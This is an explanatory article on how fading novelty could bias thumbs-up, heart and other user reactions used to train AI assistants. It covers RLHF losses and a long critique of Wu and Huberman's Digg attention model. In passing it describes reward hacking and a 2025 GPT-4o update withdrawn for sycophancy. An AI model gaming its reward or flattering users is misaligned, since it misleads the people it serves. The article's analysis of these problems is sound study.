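# Fading novelty as a source of error in user feedback that trains AI assistants

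## How user reactions are used to train AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model trained only this way completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, but then continues with unrelated web text. Developers therefore train the model further, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's replies.

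Paid raters have supplied most of these judgements. An assistant with millions of users also collects another kind of judgement at almost no cost, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a further question or a visit the next day. An *engagement signal* is any record of user behaviour that a company takes as a sign of approval or lack of approval. A *reaction* is an engagement signal attached to a particular reply, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart.

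User reactions may contain an error that has little to do with the quality of the reply, because people notice new things and then get used to them. A user might click on jokey replies in the first week and pass over them in the fifth. A company that trained on the first week's clicks would then have an assistant that kept joking after the novelty had faded. Errors in user feedback can affect released products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this signal can favour agreeable replies.

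### From judgements to a trained model

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply.

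From these pairs the team trained a *reward model*, a second language model that scores a reply with a single number. In the last stage the assistant wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. No person judged the replies at this stage, so any mistakes the reward model had learned from the rankings could affect the assistant too.

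In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the assistant is a *policy*, written $\pi$: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score that the reward model $r$ gives to the policy's replies. The second is a penalty for drift, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement and is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually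 find replies that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as *reward hacking*. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to raise its score.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a math problem is right, so the reward does not depend on anyone's taste. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly shape style and the finer qualities of a reply that are hard to specify. A taste for novelty would presumably have most of its effect on these qualities too.

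### Paid raters and ordinary users

The contractors at OpenAI had passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two of them agreed on which reply was better only about 73% of the time. They were also judging answers to other people's questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread what its author wanted.

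In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on heart reactions to Meta AI. They mainly argue that users know what their questions were for, while expert raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, which may not cover what ordinary users care about. But the users who click have had no training, have agreed to no standard, and usually see only one reply. Raters who see two replies can compare them with each other, but a user who sees one can compare it only with expectations, which come partly from earlier replies.

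Users sometimes make paired comparisons like the raters', as when ChatGPT has shown them two replies and asked which they prefer. Some companies use user reactions only to evaluate their models, not to train them. Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular models, so user reactions probably play a minor part in training most assistants, though few companies publish the proportions.

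Developers who train on user reactions give them different weight. Han and colleagues made the predicted chance of a heart one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. A second group at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), used reactions more cautiously in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They took raters' preferences as their main reward and used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the model to imitate the best ones.

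### Two ways of learning a score

The calculation differs for pairs and single clicks, but in both cases the developer chooses a *loss*, a number that grows as the reward model's predictions get worse, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

For pairs the usual choice rests on a model of preference that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one reply to another depends on the gap between their scores. Write $y_c$ for the reply the rater chose, $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is

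$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the chosen reply wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, its predicted chance of winning is 88%, and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other reply's.

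A single reaction has no loser to set against it. Here the reward model learns to predict whether the signal will occur. Let $s$ be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and let $u(x,y)$ be the model's score for the reply. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{click}} = -\big[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\big)\big]$$

When $s$ is 1, only the first half counts, and the loss is small if the model assigned a high probability to a click. When $s$ is 0, only the second half counts. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so if 3 in 100 replies of some kind get a thumbs-up, the model should learn to predict 3%.

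The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so anything that favours both equally, such as an easy question or a rater in a good mood, cancels out. The click loss uses the score of a single reply, so these effects don't cancel. Anything in the conversation that makes a click more likely can raise the score, even if it was there before the assistant replied. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when their models of user reactions relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

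### What the signals record and what they miss

The two Meta groups used or considered most of the signals a chat product can collect. The limits listed in the table come partly from their reports and partly from the nature of each signal.

| Signal | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The user marks a reply as good | Earlier steps that made the answer possible: users often skip a clarifying question and reward the final answer |
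| Thumbs-down | The user marks a reply as bad | The reason, and everyone who left without complaining |
| Heart | The user presses and holds a reply and picks a heart | Much plain, practical help: hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and around goodbyes |
| Written feedback | The user types a comment on a reply | Most contented users, who have little reason to write |
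| Continued conversation | The user sends another message, within ten minutes in Meta's version | Whether the user went on out of interest or because the first answer failed |
| Tone of the next message | The user's following message sounds pleased or displeased | Users who got what they needed and stopped |
| Return visit | The user comes back, for instance the next day | Which reply, if any, brought the user back |

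The largest omission from this data is the opinion of users who don't react. About one Meta AI message in a thousand received a heart, and Han and colleagues labelled every reply without one as 0, whether the user was annoyed, was satisfied and closed the app, or never discovered that holding a finger on a message brings up a heart. The team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of its one million training examples so that the model had enough positive cases to learn from, but the other 900,000 were still replies without a heart.

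People who never click therefore appear in the data only as zeros. If they tend to ask about tax forms while the people who click tend to chat, the reward model can learn that answers about tax forms are bad. Something close to this happened at Meta. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict reactions by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply. The heart model that Han and colleagues trained was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

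### Approval that lasts, and usefulness

Suppose an assistant starts opening its comments on job applications with warm praise. In the first week, users give a thumbs-up to 8 of every 100 such replies. A month later, when the praise is familiar, the figure has dropped to 5, and it stays there. The extra 3 were a *novelty effect*, a change in behaviour that occurs because something is new and fades with exposure. The 5 in 100 is the *settled approval*, the rate at which users approve of this kind of reply once it is no longer new to them.

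Neither number shows whether the letters got anyone an interview, so neither measures *usefulness*, meaning how well a reply serves the user's purpose, judged with knowledge of the outcome. A blunt reply that told applicants to cut the second page might settle at 2 thumbs-up in 100 and still get more of them hired. A company that removed the novelty effect perfectly would correct its figure for praise from 8 to 5, but would still favor praise over the better advice. Correcting for novelty can recover settled approval but not, by itself, usefulness, and arguments about biased feedback go wrong when they treat the two as the same.

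### The conjecture in four links

The worry about novelty is a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Attention to new things fades.
2. Popularity therefore reflects novelty more than usefulness.
3. Users' reactions to AI assistants share this property.
4. Training on those reactions therefore distorts the assistant, pulling it towards what is new to users and away from what serves them.

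The conjecture starts from *Novelty and Collective Attention*, in which Wu and Huberman (2007) claimed only the first link, based on votes for news stories on the website Digg. They didn't measure whether the stories were useful, and they attributed the slowdown in votes to both a story's loss of novelty and its disappearance from the front page. In *Popularity, Novelty and Attention*, Wu and Huberman (2008) gave popularity, novelty and position on the page separate factors and left all other influences in a random term, which would include any effect of a story's worth on its votes. Neither paper ranks novelty against usefulness.

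The second link does not follow from the first either. If attention to good and bad stories faded at the same rate, every story would get fewer votes but their ranking would stay the same. Findings about news also may not apply to assistants, because a reply in a private chat has one reader, no front page and no public vote count. Digg votes might be a fair guide to quality even if reactions to assistants are not, or the reverse.

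The last link depends on the users and, just as much, on how much weight a company gives to reactions in training, what other rewards compete with them, and how strongly $\beta$ limits changes to the policy. A weaker form of this link could hold even if the second link is overstated. Novelty can do some damage without outweighing usefulness if it makes users react better to some kinds of reply than to others that would have served them better.

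## Wu and Huberman's model of fading attention

The evidence for the first link, that attention to new things fades, came from votes on Digg, a site where users submitted news stories they had found online. A new story went to a page called "Upcoming Stories". Members could vote for, or "digg", stories they liked, and the site showed each story's vote total beside its headline. If a story gathered enough votes quickly enough, an algorithm moved it to the front page, where far more people saw it. Otherwise it eventually dropped out of sight. Newer stories pushed older ones off the front page, usually within one to two hours.

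Wu and Huberman, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Palo Alto, studied attention on Digg because its users, about a million of them, were a much larger group than a laboratory experiment could hold. Their first data set was the final vote counts of all 29,864 stories that reached the front page in 2006. For the second, they recorded the votes on 1,110 stories minute by minute for 24 hours after each reached the front page. Their preprint dates this tracking to January 2006 in one place and January 2007 in three others. The later date is more likely, since they took the final counts for the first set on January 9, 2007.

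Both sets contain only stories that had done well enough to reach the front page. The study therefore describes how attention to successful stories fades, and does not cover the many submissions that few people noticed.

The final vote counts were very uneven. Zyga's (2007) news article about the work, *Researchers Study to Investigate Collective Attention*, reported that more than half of the stories received between 200 and 800 votes, while a handful passed 3,000. Wu and Huberman found that the counts roughly followed a *log-normal distribution*, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a mean of 6.546 and a standard deviation of 0.6626. Under this distribution, the median story would have about 700 votes, and two thirds of stories would have between about 360 and 1,350. The share with between 200 and 800 votes would be 55%, consistent with Zyga's figure.

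The fit was good but not perfect. By Wu and Huberman's statistical test, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about 9% of the time. Slightly more stories had very high counts than predicted, which they attributed to Digg's lists of top stories, where a story stayed easy to find long after others had gone.

### Growth that slows with age

In the model, popular stories spread faster because more people pass them on, but every story spreads more slowly as it gets older.

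Take the first process alone. Let $N_t$ be the number of people who know a story $t$ minutes after it reaches the front page, which Wu and Huberman measured by its votes. If each minute brings in a random fraction $X_t$ of the number already reached, then

$$N_t = (1 + X_t)\,N_{t-1}$$

The fractions $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are positive and independent, and all come from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is 0.05, a story with 100 votes gains about 5 in the next minute, and a story with 200 gains about 10. Growth can't continue at this rate, because 100 votes would become about 1,900 after an hour and more than 600,000 after three hours, on a site with a million users.

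The second process enters through the *novelty factor* $r_t$, a number that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the story ages:

$$N_t = (1 + r_t X_t)\,N_{t-1}$$

When $r_t$ has fallen to 0.2, the average growth in the example is 1% a minute, down from 5%. The story still gains votes, but the gains no longer compound into a large increase, and the total levels off.

Two features of this equation limit what anyone can conclude from it. First, the novelty factor depends only on how long ago the story reached the front page. It is the same for a reader who has seen the headline six times and one who has just arrived, so it doesn't measure *exposure count*, the number of times a given user has encountered something. Second, the growth fractions have the same distribution for every story, so in the model a story that ends with 3,000 votes differs from one that ends with 300 only by chance. Real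 stories surely also differed in how interesting they were, but the equation has no term for that.

### Why the totals are log-normal

Applying the equation minute after minute gives a product:

$$N_t = N_0\,(1 + r_1X_1)(1 + r_2X_2)\cdots(1 + r_tX_t)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a small number $z$, $\log(1+z)$ is close to $z$ itself (for 0.05 it is 0.049), so over short steps of a minute

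$$\log N_t - \log N_0 \;\approx\; \sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s X_s$$

The right-hand side is a discounted sum, in which each minute's luck counts for less than the luck of the minute before. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random amounts is approximately normal if no small group of them dominates it. The logarithm of the vote count should therefore be roughly normal, and the count itself roughly log-normal. The fit is only approximate because $r_t$ falls, so the early minutes contribute a large share of the spread.

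The same reasoning explains why a few stories get far more attention than the rest. A story that happens to do well in its first ten minutes has a larger base, and every later gain is a percentage of that base.

The reasoning should also hold partway through a story's life, and Wu and Huberman checked this at two hours. The logarithms of the 1,110 counts then had a mean of 5.925, which corresponds to a median of about 370 votes, and the log-normal curve fitted well. But this fit is weak evidence of fading, because the model would still produce log-normal counts, only much larger ones, if $r_t$ stayed at 1 forever.

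### A straight line, and a slip in its derivation

A second test compared the stories' average growth with its spread. For each minute $t$ over 24 hours, Wu and Huberman calculated $\log N_t - \log N_0$ for all 1,110 stories and plotted the mean of those values against their variance. The 1,440 points lay roughly on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 6.947. When the variance reached 0.2, for example, the mean was about 1.39, so a typical story had four times its starting votes.

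According to the preprint, the model predicts a constant ratio of the discounted sum's mean to its variance. The mean is $\mu\sum r_s$, and the preprint gives the variance as $\sigma^2\sum r_s$, so the sums cancel and the ratio is $\mu/\sigma^2$.

The variance is wrong, however. Multiplying a random quantity by $r$ multiplies its variance by $r^2$, so for independent $X_s$ the ratio should be

$$\frac{\mu\sum r_s}{\sigma^2\sum r_s^2}$$

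This ratio is not constant. If $r$ is 1 in the first minute and 0.5 in the second, the two sums after two minutes are 1.5 and 1.25, and the ratio has risen from 1 to 1.2. With the curve that Wu and Huberman later fitted to $r_t$, the ratio would rise about fourfold over the day, and the points would curve upwards instead of following a straight line.

So the straight line is a real pattern in the data, but it doesn't confirm the equation as written. It fits a similar equation in which the mean and variance of each minute's growth both shrink in proportion to $r_t$. That could happen if ageing made new votes rarer without changing how they arrived, because the variance of a count of rare independent events is proportional to its mean. The error has little effect on the rest of the work because the estimate of $r_t$ uses only the means.

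### Estimating the novelty factor

Let $m_t$ be the average of $\log N_t$ over all the stories. In the model it rises by $r_t\mu$ in minute $t$. In the first minute, where $r_1$ is 1, it rises by $\mu$. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown $\mu$:

$$r_t = \frac{m_t - m_{t-1}}{m_1 - m_0}$$

If the average logarithm rose by 0.04 in the first minute and by 0.01 in the thirtieth, $r_{30}$ would be 0.25.

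The estimated factor fell very fast for two to three hours and was below 0.03 after three. Wu and Huberman compared its path with two standard curves. An exponential loses the same proportion in every minute, and $r_t$ fell more slowly than that. A power law loses the same proportion each time the age doubles, and $r_t$ fell faster than that. They settled on a curve in between, a *stretched exponential*, with $t$ in minutes:

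$$r_t \approx e^{-0.4\,t^{0.4}}$$

Wu and Huberman chose the formula because it matched the data, rather than deriving it from a theory of attention. The match is approximate. The formula gives 0.04 at three hours, somewhat above the measured value, and 0.67 at one minute, where the model sets $r_1$ to 1.

Physicists often find stretched exponentials where many processes decay at different speeds. Wu and Huberman suggested that this happened on Digg, where topic and time of day affected how fast a story faded. Suppose half of all stories lose half their novelty every 5 minutes and the other half every hour. The average falls by three quarters in the first hour, when the fast group fades almost completely, but only by half in the second, so the average curve describes neither group. Zyga reported that individual stories tended to fade exponentially, which would fit this account, though the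 preprint shows only the average.

Zyga also described the curve as the decline in a story's rate of votes. More precisely, $r_t$ scales growth relative to the votes a story already has. A story with 600 votes and a factor of 0.25 gains as many votes per minute, on average, as one with 150 votes and a factor of 1. Early on, votes per minute therefore fall more slowly than $r_t$, and can even rise.

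### Two meanings of half-life

Wu and Huberman gave the half-life of the novelty factor as 69 minutes. Most readers would take this to mean that $r_t$ drops to one half after 69 minutes. It drops to one half much sooner, as a short calculation shows:

$$e^{-0.4\,t^{0.4}} = 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.4\,t^{0.4} = 0.693 \;\Rightarrow\; t = 1.733^{2.5} \approx 4 \text{ minutes}$$

(This counts from time zero, where the formula equals 1. Counting from the first minute, where the formula gives 0.67, the factor takes until about minute 12 to halve.)

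The 69 minutes refers to the area under the curve. It is the time $\tau$ by which half of the total area has accumulated, so that as much area lies before it as after it:

$$\int_0^{\tau} r_t\,dt \;=\; \int_{\tau}^{\infty} r_t\,dt$$

Replacing $r_t$ with the fitted formula and substituting $u = 0.4\,t^{0.4}$ turns both sides into standard integrals of $u^{1.5}e^{-u}$. The total area is 32.8 minutes. Half of it lies below $u = 2.176$, according to tables of the gamma distribution, which corresponds to $\tau = (2.176/0.4)^{2.5} \approx 69$ minutes.

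For an ordinary exponential, the two definitions give the same answer, which is probably why "half-life" causes no confusion elsewhere. A stretched exponential, however, drops steeply and then has a long tail that contains much of the area under the curve.

| Minutes on from the front page | Novelty factor $r_t$ | Share of the total area so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 15% |
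| 60 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 69 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 180 | 0.04 | 73% |
| 1,440 | 0.0007 | 99% |

In the model, a story's expected growth, measured in logarithms, is proportional to the area. A typical story completes half of its growth on that scale in 69 minutes. A story that will end with 16 times its starting votes has 4 times as many at that point, which is a quarter of its final total.

By the formula, the factor takes 4 minutes to fall to one half, another 18 to reach one quarter and another 39 to reach one eighth. Because attention does not keep halving every 4 minutes, or every 69, anyone applying the Digg result to another setting needs the whole curve.

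Wu and Huberman thought the 69 minutes fitted well with the one to two hours that a story usually spent on the front page, but the two figures would also agree if stories faded mainly because they moved down the page. Huberman told Zyga that the theory could help a website decide whether to show its newest or its most popular stories first, a question he and Wu took up in their 2008 paper.

### Attention in other media

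At the end of their 2007 paper, Wu and Huberman wrote that the speed of decay depends on the medium but that "its functional form is universal". They had measured only one website, so this was a prediction about all the others. Later researchers have tested a range of media and found several different curves.

One mismatch comes from Digg itself. *Lognormal distribution in the digg online social network* describes experiments over five years that again found log-normal vote counts for stories on the first front page. But the growth factor fell linearly with time, whereas a stretched exponential loses most of its height at the start. Many patterns of fading lead to log-normal totals, so both results can be consistent with the same final counts.

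*Dynamics and biases of online attention* tracked views of Wikipedia articles about air crashes. Views usually jumped within five days of an article's creation and then fell exponentially. The researchers allowed the rate of decline to change at two points, dividing it into three stretches, each with a fast or slow exponential fall. They attributed the decline to both fading novelty and competition from newer items.

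Deaths of public figures produced another shape. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged 2,362 series of mentions over the 400 days after a death and fitted them with a power law plus a constant:

$$S(t) = a\,t^{-b} + c$$

The first part represents *communicative memory*, the burst of talk after the death, and the constant represents *cultural memory*, the level of attention the person had built up while alive. The exponent $b$ was 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter, so each time the number of days since the death doubled, the burst shrank to about 40% of its size in the news and 34% on Twitter. The burst fell below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

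The sum of a fast and a slow exponential describes the decline in attention over years well. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) reviews this result, which covers citations of scientific papers and patents as well as online attention to songs, films and biographies. Supporters of this curve also called it universal, but the paper argues that a pattern measured year by year would not apply from day to day, and proposes a separate two-phase model for daily views on Wikipedia.

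These comparisons are inexact because most of the later work measured the amount of attention, such as views or mentions, while $r_t$ measures growth relative to votes already received. The two decline in the same way only late in a story's life, when its total has almost stopped changing. Over a limited period, a stretched exponential and a sum of two exponentials can also be hard to tell apart. Still, a linear decline and a power law with a constant are different enough from Wu and Huberman's curve that the strict claim of universality looks wrong. The evidence better supports the claim that attention to a new item usually falls after an initial burst, often quickly and then more slowly.

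A model of user reactions to an AI assistant would need a constant term, like the one in the data on public figures, for approval that remains after novelty fades. Wu and Huberman's factor falls to zero, which is reasonable for day-old news, but users may keep approving of a familiar kind of reply. The warm praise for job applications, for example, settled at 5 thumbs-up in 100. A curve that must end at zero would count all of that approval as novelty.

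### Fading that gets faster

The speed of fading can also change within a single medium. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) looked at the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter, hour by hour, in about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The average height of the peaks barely changed, but hashtags reached them sooner and lost popularity sooner afterwards.

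Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that rises and falls had become steeper over time in a century of phrases from books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and comments on Reddit. Citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia articles showed almost no acceleration. The team suggests that popularity may matter less for scientific papers and Wikipedia, which people use mainly as sources of knowledge.

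Their explanation treats fading differently from the Digg model. Wu and Huberman put in $r_t$ as a function of time and measured it. In the newer model, topics lose attention because people have had enough of them and because other topics compete. If $L_i(t)$ is the amount of content about topic $i$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_i}{dt} = r_p L_i\left(1 - \frac{r_c}{K}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-\alpha(t-t')}L_i(t')\,dt' - c\sum_{j\neq i}L_j\right)$$

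Here $r_p$ is the rate at which people produce content by imitating what is already popular. The integral adds up recent content on the same topic, with older content counting for less at a rate set by $\alpha$. People consume this content at the rate $r_c$, and the topic becomes more boring as they consume more of it. The last term is competition from all other topics, with strength $c$, and $K$ sets how much content the topic can sustain. A new topic grows fast because there is little old content to make it boring. As content accumulates, the topic becomes more boring and newer topics replace it.

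When the team raised the rates of production and consumption together, the simulated topics rose and fell faster while their peaks stayed about the same height, as on Twitter. The number of tweets a week containing a top hashtag had doubled between late 2013 and the end of 2016, from two million to four million. Other explanations could fit the trend, but if this one is right, how fast novelty fades depends on how much people are consuming and what else is available. A figure such as 69 minutes would then apply only to Digg at one time, and a company could not use it to correct reactions to an assistant. The company would have to measure the fading among its own users, and measure it again as their habits changed.

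## Whether popularity reflects novelty, visibility or quality

The second link of the conjecture is that popularity reflects novelty more than usefulness. Wu and Huberman's model of Digg offers little support for this, because every story in it loses novelty at the same speed.

Take two stories, A and B, that reach the front page in the same minute with the same number of votes. After $t$ minutes the gap between them is

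$$\log N_t^A - \log N_t^B \;\approx\; \sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s\,(X_s^A - X_s^B)$$

The novelty factor $r_s$ multiplies the growth of stories A and B by the same number, so it can't put either ahead. If A has twice as many votes as B after a day, the difference comes from the growth fractions $X_s$. These cover everything about a story except its age, including how interesting it was, its subject and luck.

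Age matters when stories of different ages compete at the same moment. The fitted formula gives a novelty factor of 0.47 at five minutes and 0.04 at three hours, so a five-minute-old story with 100 votes should gain votes as fast as a three-hour-old story with more than 1,100. A list of the stories gaining votes fastest would heavily favour new ones, while a list ranked by total votes would favour older stories, which have had longer to collect them.

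This argument has a gap, because the curve is an average over stories that faded at different speeds. The logarithm of a story's votes grows in proportion to the area under its curve. If story A multiplies its votes by 16, then story B, with the same luck but 20% more area, multiplies its votes by about 28. Novelty could therefore change the final ranking if some kinds of story stayed fresh for longer. Wu and Huberman published only the average, so their paper doesn't show how large this effect was. The effect might not be a distortion, since a story can stay interesting because it is worth reading.

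The model treats the growth fractions as pure luck, but they could also reflect lasting differences in quality. If some stories were consistently better than others, the variance of the logarithm of votes would grow with the square of its mean. This would bend the plot of mean against variance in the opposite direction from the curve that the corrected derivation predicts. A mixture of luck and lasting quality could therefore come closer than luck alone to the straight line in the Digg data.

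### Links that move down the page

A story on Digg slid down the page as it aged, so either its age or its position could have caused its loss of votes. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Why does attention to web articles fall with time?*, argued that position was the cause. They used the access logs of two small websites, which recorded the page each visitor had come from. When a blog linked to one of these sites, the daily number of visitors from the blog showed how much attention the blog entry was still getting.

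A set of 188 blog entries and news articles had each sent more than 100 visitors. For 151 of them, on 111 sites, attention after $t$ days was roughly proportional to $1/t^{\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 and was most often around 1.5. With an exponent of 1.5, attention drops by about 65% each time the entry's age doubles.

To explain the power law, Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that a link slipping from first to second place loses the same share of its clicks as one slipping from tenth to twentieth. Clicks then fall as a power of position. On a page that gains one new link a day at the top, a link's position equals its age in days, so clicks also fall as a power of age, even if readers never lose interest. Reality Carnival, a site that worked this way, linked to two of the pages at different times. One link drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as the other, but clicks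 on both fell with almost the same exponent.

On forums, a new reply sends an old thread back to the top, and visits from the forums jumped on days with new replies. Visits from one thread peaked two months after it began. A novelty factor that depends only on age can't rise again like this. But a new reply also gives people something new to read, so the jumps don't isolate the effect of position.

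Simkin and Roychowdhury then tested the effect of position directly. Each day for four months, they moved all 23 links on a page by one place, so that differences in the links' appeal would average out. Clicks fell by only 24% for each doubling of the position number (an exponent of 0.4). They concluded that position was probably not the only cause of fading. However, their test may understate the effect of position, because all 23 links stayed on one page, while a blog entry eventually moves to back pages that few readers open.

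### Digg without a novelty factor

Hogg and Lerman (2009), in *Stochastic Models of User-Contributory Web Sites*, modelled voting on Digg without assuming that stories lose novelty. In their model, the rate at which a story gains votes is the rate at which users see it multiplied by its *interestingness*, the probability that a user who sees it will vote for it. Users find stories on the front page, in the list of upcoming stories or through a feature that shows what their friends have submitted and voted for. Voting slows because newer stories push older ones out of view. Hogg and Lerman estimated that only about one user in six looked beyond the first page of a list.

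They fitted the model to 2,152 stories from May 2006, of which 510 had reached the front page. Interestingness among those 510 was roughly log-normal, so vote totals may be uneven because some stories appeal to more people. Wu and Huberman's model instead attributes the unevenness to random gains that compound.

The model's typical error for front-page stories was 14% of the votes. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Hogg and Lerman chose each story's interestingness to match that story's votes. When they used only the first four observations of each story, the error rose to 34%. The predicted totals still had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones, compared with 0.75 for a simple projection of the early voting rate. They accepted that stories also lose novelty and suggested adding this to the model as a fall in interestingness over time.

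Votes can also slow because fewer users are left who have not seen the story. Hogg and Lerman (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Digg*, included this effect in a model of 3,553 stories and three million votes from June 2009. Each user can vote for a story only once, and the model tracks how many users have not yet seen it. Followers of the person who submitted a front-page story see it on their next visit, and the average user visited about once every six hours. At that rate, the number of followers who have not seen the story halves about every 4.3 hours, and their votes slow equally fast although none of them has lost interest. Hogg and Lerman noted that stories might also become "old news" over periods longer than the day they studied.

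Part of the fall in $r_t$ may come from the way Wu and Huberman calculated it, as growth relative to the votes a story already has. Suppose a story reaches the front page with 50 votes and then gains 3 a minute. In the first minute its total grows by 6%. After two hours it has 410 votes, close to the real median of about 370. After three hours it has 590, and another 3 add only 0.5%. Its novelty factor is then 0.09, even though it is still gaining votes at the same rate.

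The measured factor at three hours was below 0.03, so voting on real stories did slow down, perhaps to a third of its early rate or less. But most of the drop from 1 could come from dividing by a growing total. Relative growth is the right measure if each voter brings in more voters, as Wu and Huberman assumed, but it is misleading if people mostly find stories on the front page. In the 2009 data, most votes came from users who did not follow any earlier voter, which fits the front-page explanation better.

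### Age and position on the same page

In their 2008 paper, Wu and Huberman tried to separate novelty from position by giving each of the front page's 15 slots a factor of its own:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,(1 + a_i\,r_t\,X_t)$$

Here $a_i$ is the position factor for slot $i$, and $X_t$ now has a mean of 1. They measured growth over five-minute intervals in which a story stayed in the same slot, and collected 1,220 measurements for the top slot alone. The position factor was 0.120 for the top slot, 0.106 for the next, and 0.08 on average over the whole page. A story in second place would grow 12% more slowly than a story of the same age in first place.

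Digg sorted this page by age, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a story's age from that of its position. If a new story had arrived exactly every 20 minutes, the story in second place would always have been between 20 and 40 minutes old and the one in first place always younger, so stories of the same age would never have held different positions. Because stories arrived irregularly, a 40-minute-old story could still be at the top after a quiet period or already be fourth after a busy one. Wu and Huberman found that growth fell with age even among stories in the top position, so position can't explain that decline.

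Their estimates probably still overstate the effect of age. They fixed $r_t$ at the curve from their 2007 paper instead of estimating it together with $a_i$. That curve came from stories that moved down the page as they aged, so it already included some of the effect of position. Growing vote totals and a shrinking number of people who had not seen the story could also explain part of the fall within the top slot.

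One detail in the 2008 paper supports novelty as the explanation. With 15 slots and a new story every 20 minutes, a story would stay on the front page for five hours, rather than the one to two hours given in the 2007 paper. Hogg and Lerman's figures for May 2006 imply about five and a half hours. If the longer times are right, the average story's growth had almost stopped at three hours, when it was only about 60% of the way down the page, so leaving the front page can't have caused the slowdown.

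Cleaner evidence comes from Yahoo, where an article could stay in one prominent slot. In *Online Models for Content Optimization*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues measured clicks per view, which doesn't fall merely because fewer people visit. A typical article's click rate still dropped while it held the slot, which they attributed to users seeing it more than once. They couldn't say exactly how much each repeated view mattered, because people often load a page without noticing every headline on it. The drop may also be partly because users who want an article tend to click early, so later views come increasingly from people who never wanted it.

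*Spatio-Temporal Models for Estimating Click-through Rate* (2009) describes a model of clicks on the same part of Yahoo's page. The model starts with the chance that a user clicks an article on first seeing it, then adjusts that chance using the user's record of repeated exposure. This record is a much closer measure of exposure count than the article's age, since an old article can be new to the user.

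### Which stories to show first

Wu and Huberman used their position factors to simulate a news page and compare ways of ordering it. A new story arrived every 20 minutes on average, starting with one vote, and the lowest-ranked story dropped off the page. Each simulation covered 500,000 minutes, nearly a year.

| Ordering | Story at the top | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | The youngest | 514,315 |
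| Most popular first | The one with the largest $N_t$ | 355 |
| Greedy | The one with the largest $N_t r_t$, which should gain most votes in the next step | 452,402 |
| Mixed | The one with the largest $0.6\log N_t + \log r_t$ | 556,444 |

Ordering by popularity failed because a new story, with one vote, always ranked last and dropped off the page at once. The 15 original stories stayed there all year, long after anyone had stopped voting for them. A real site can easily avoid this. Digg, for example, had a list of popular stories that included only those from the past 24 hours. The mixed ordering, which used both votes and age, did 8% better than showing the newest stories first.

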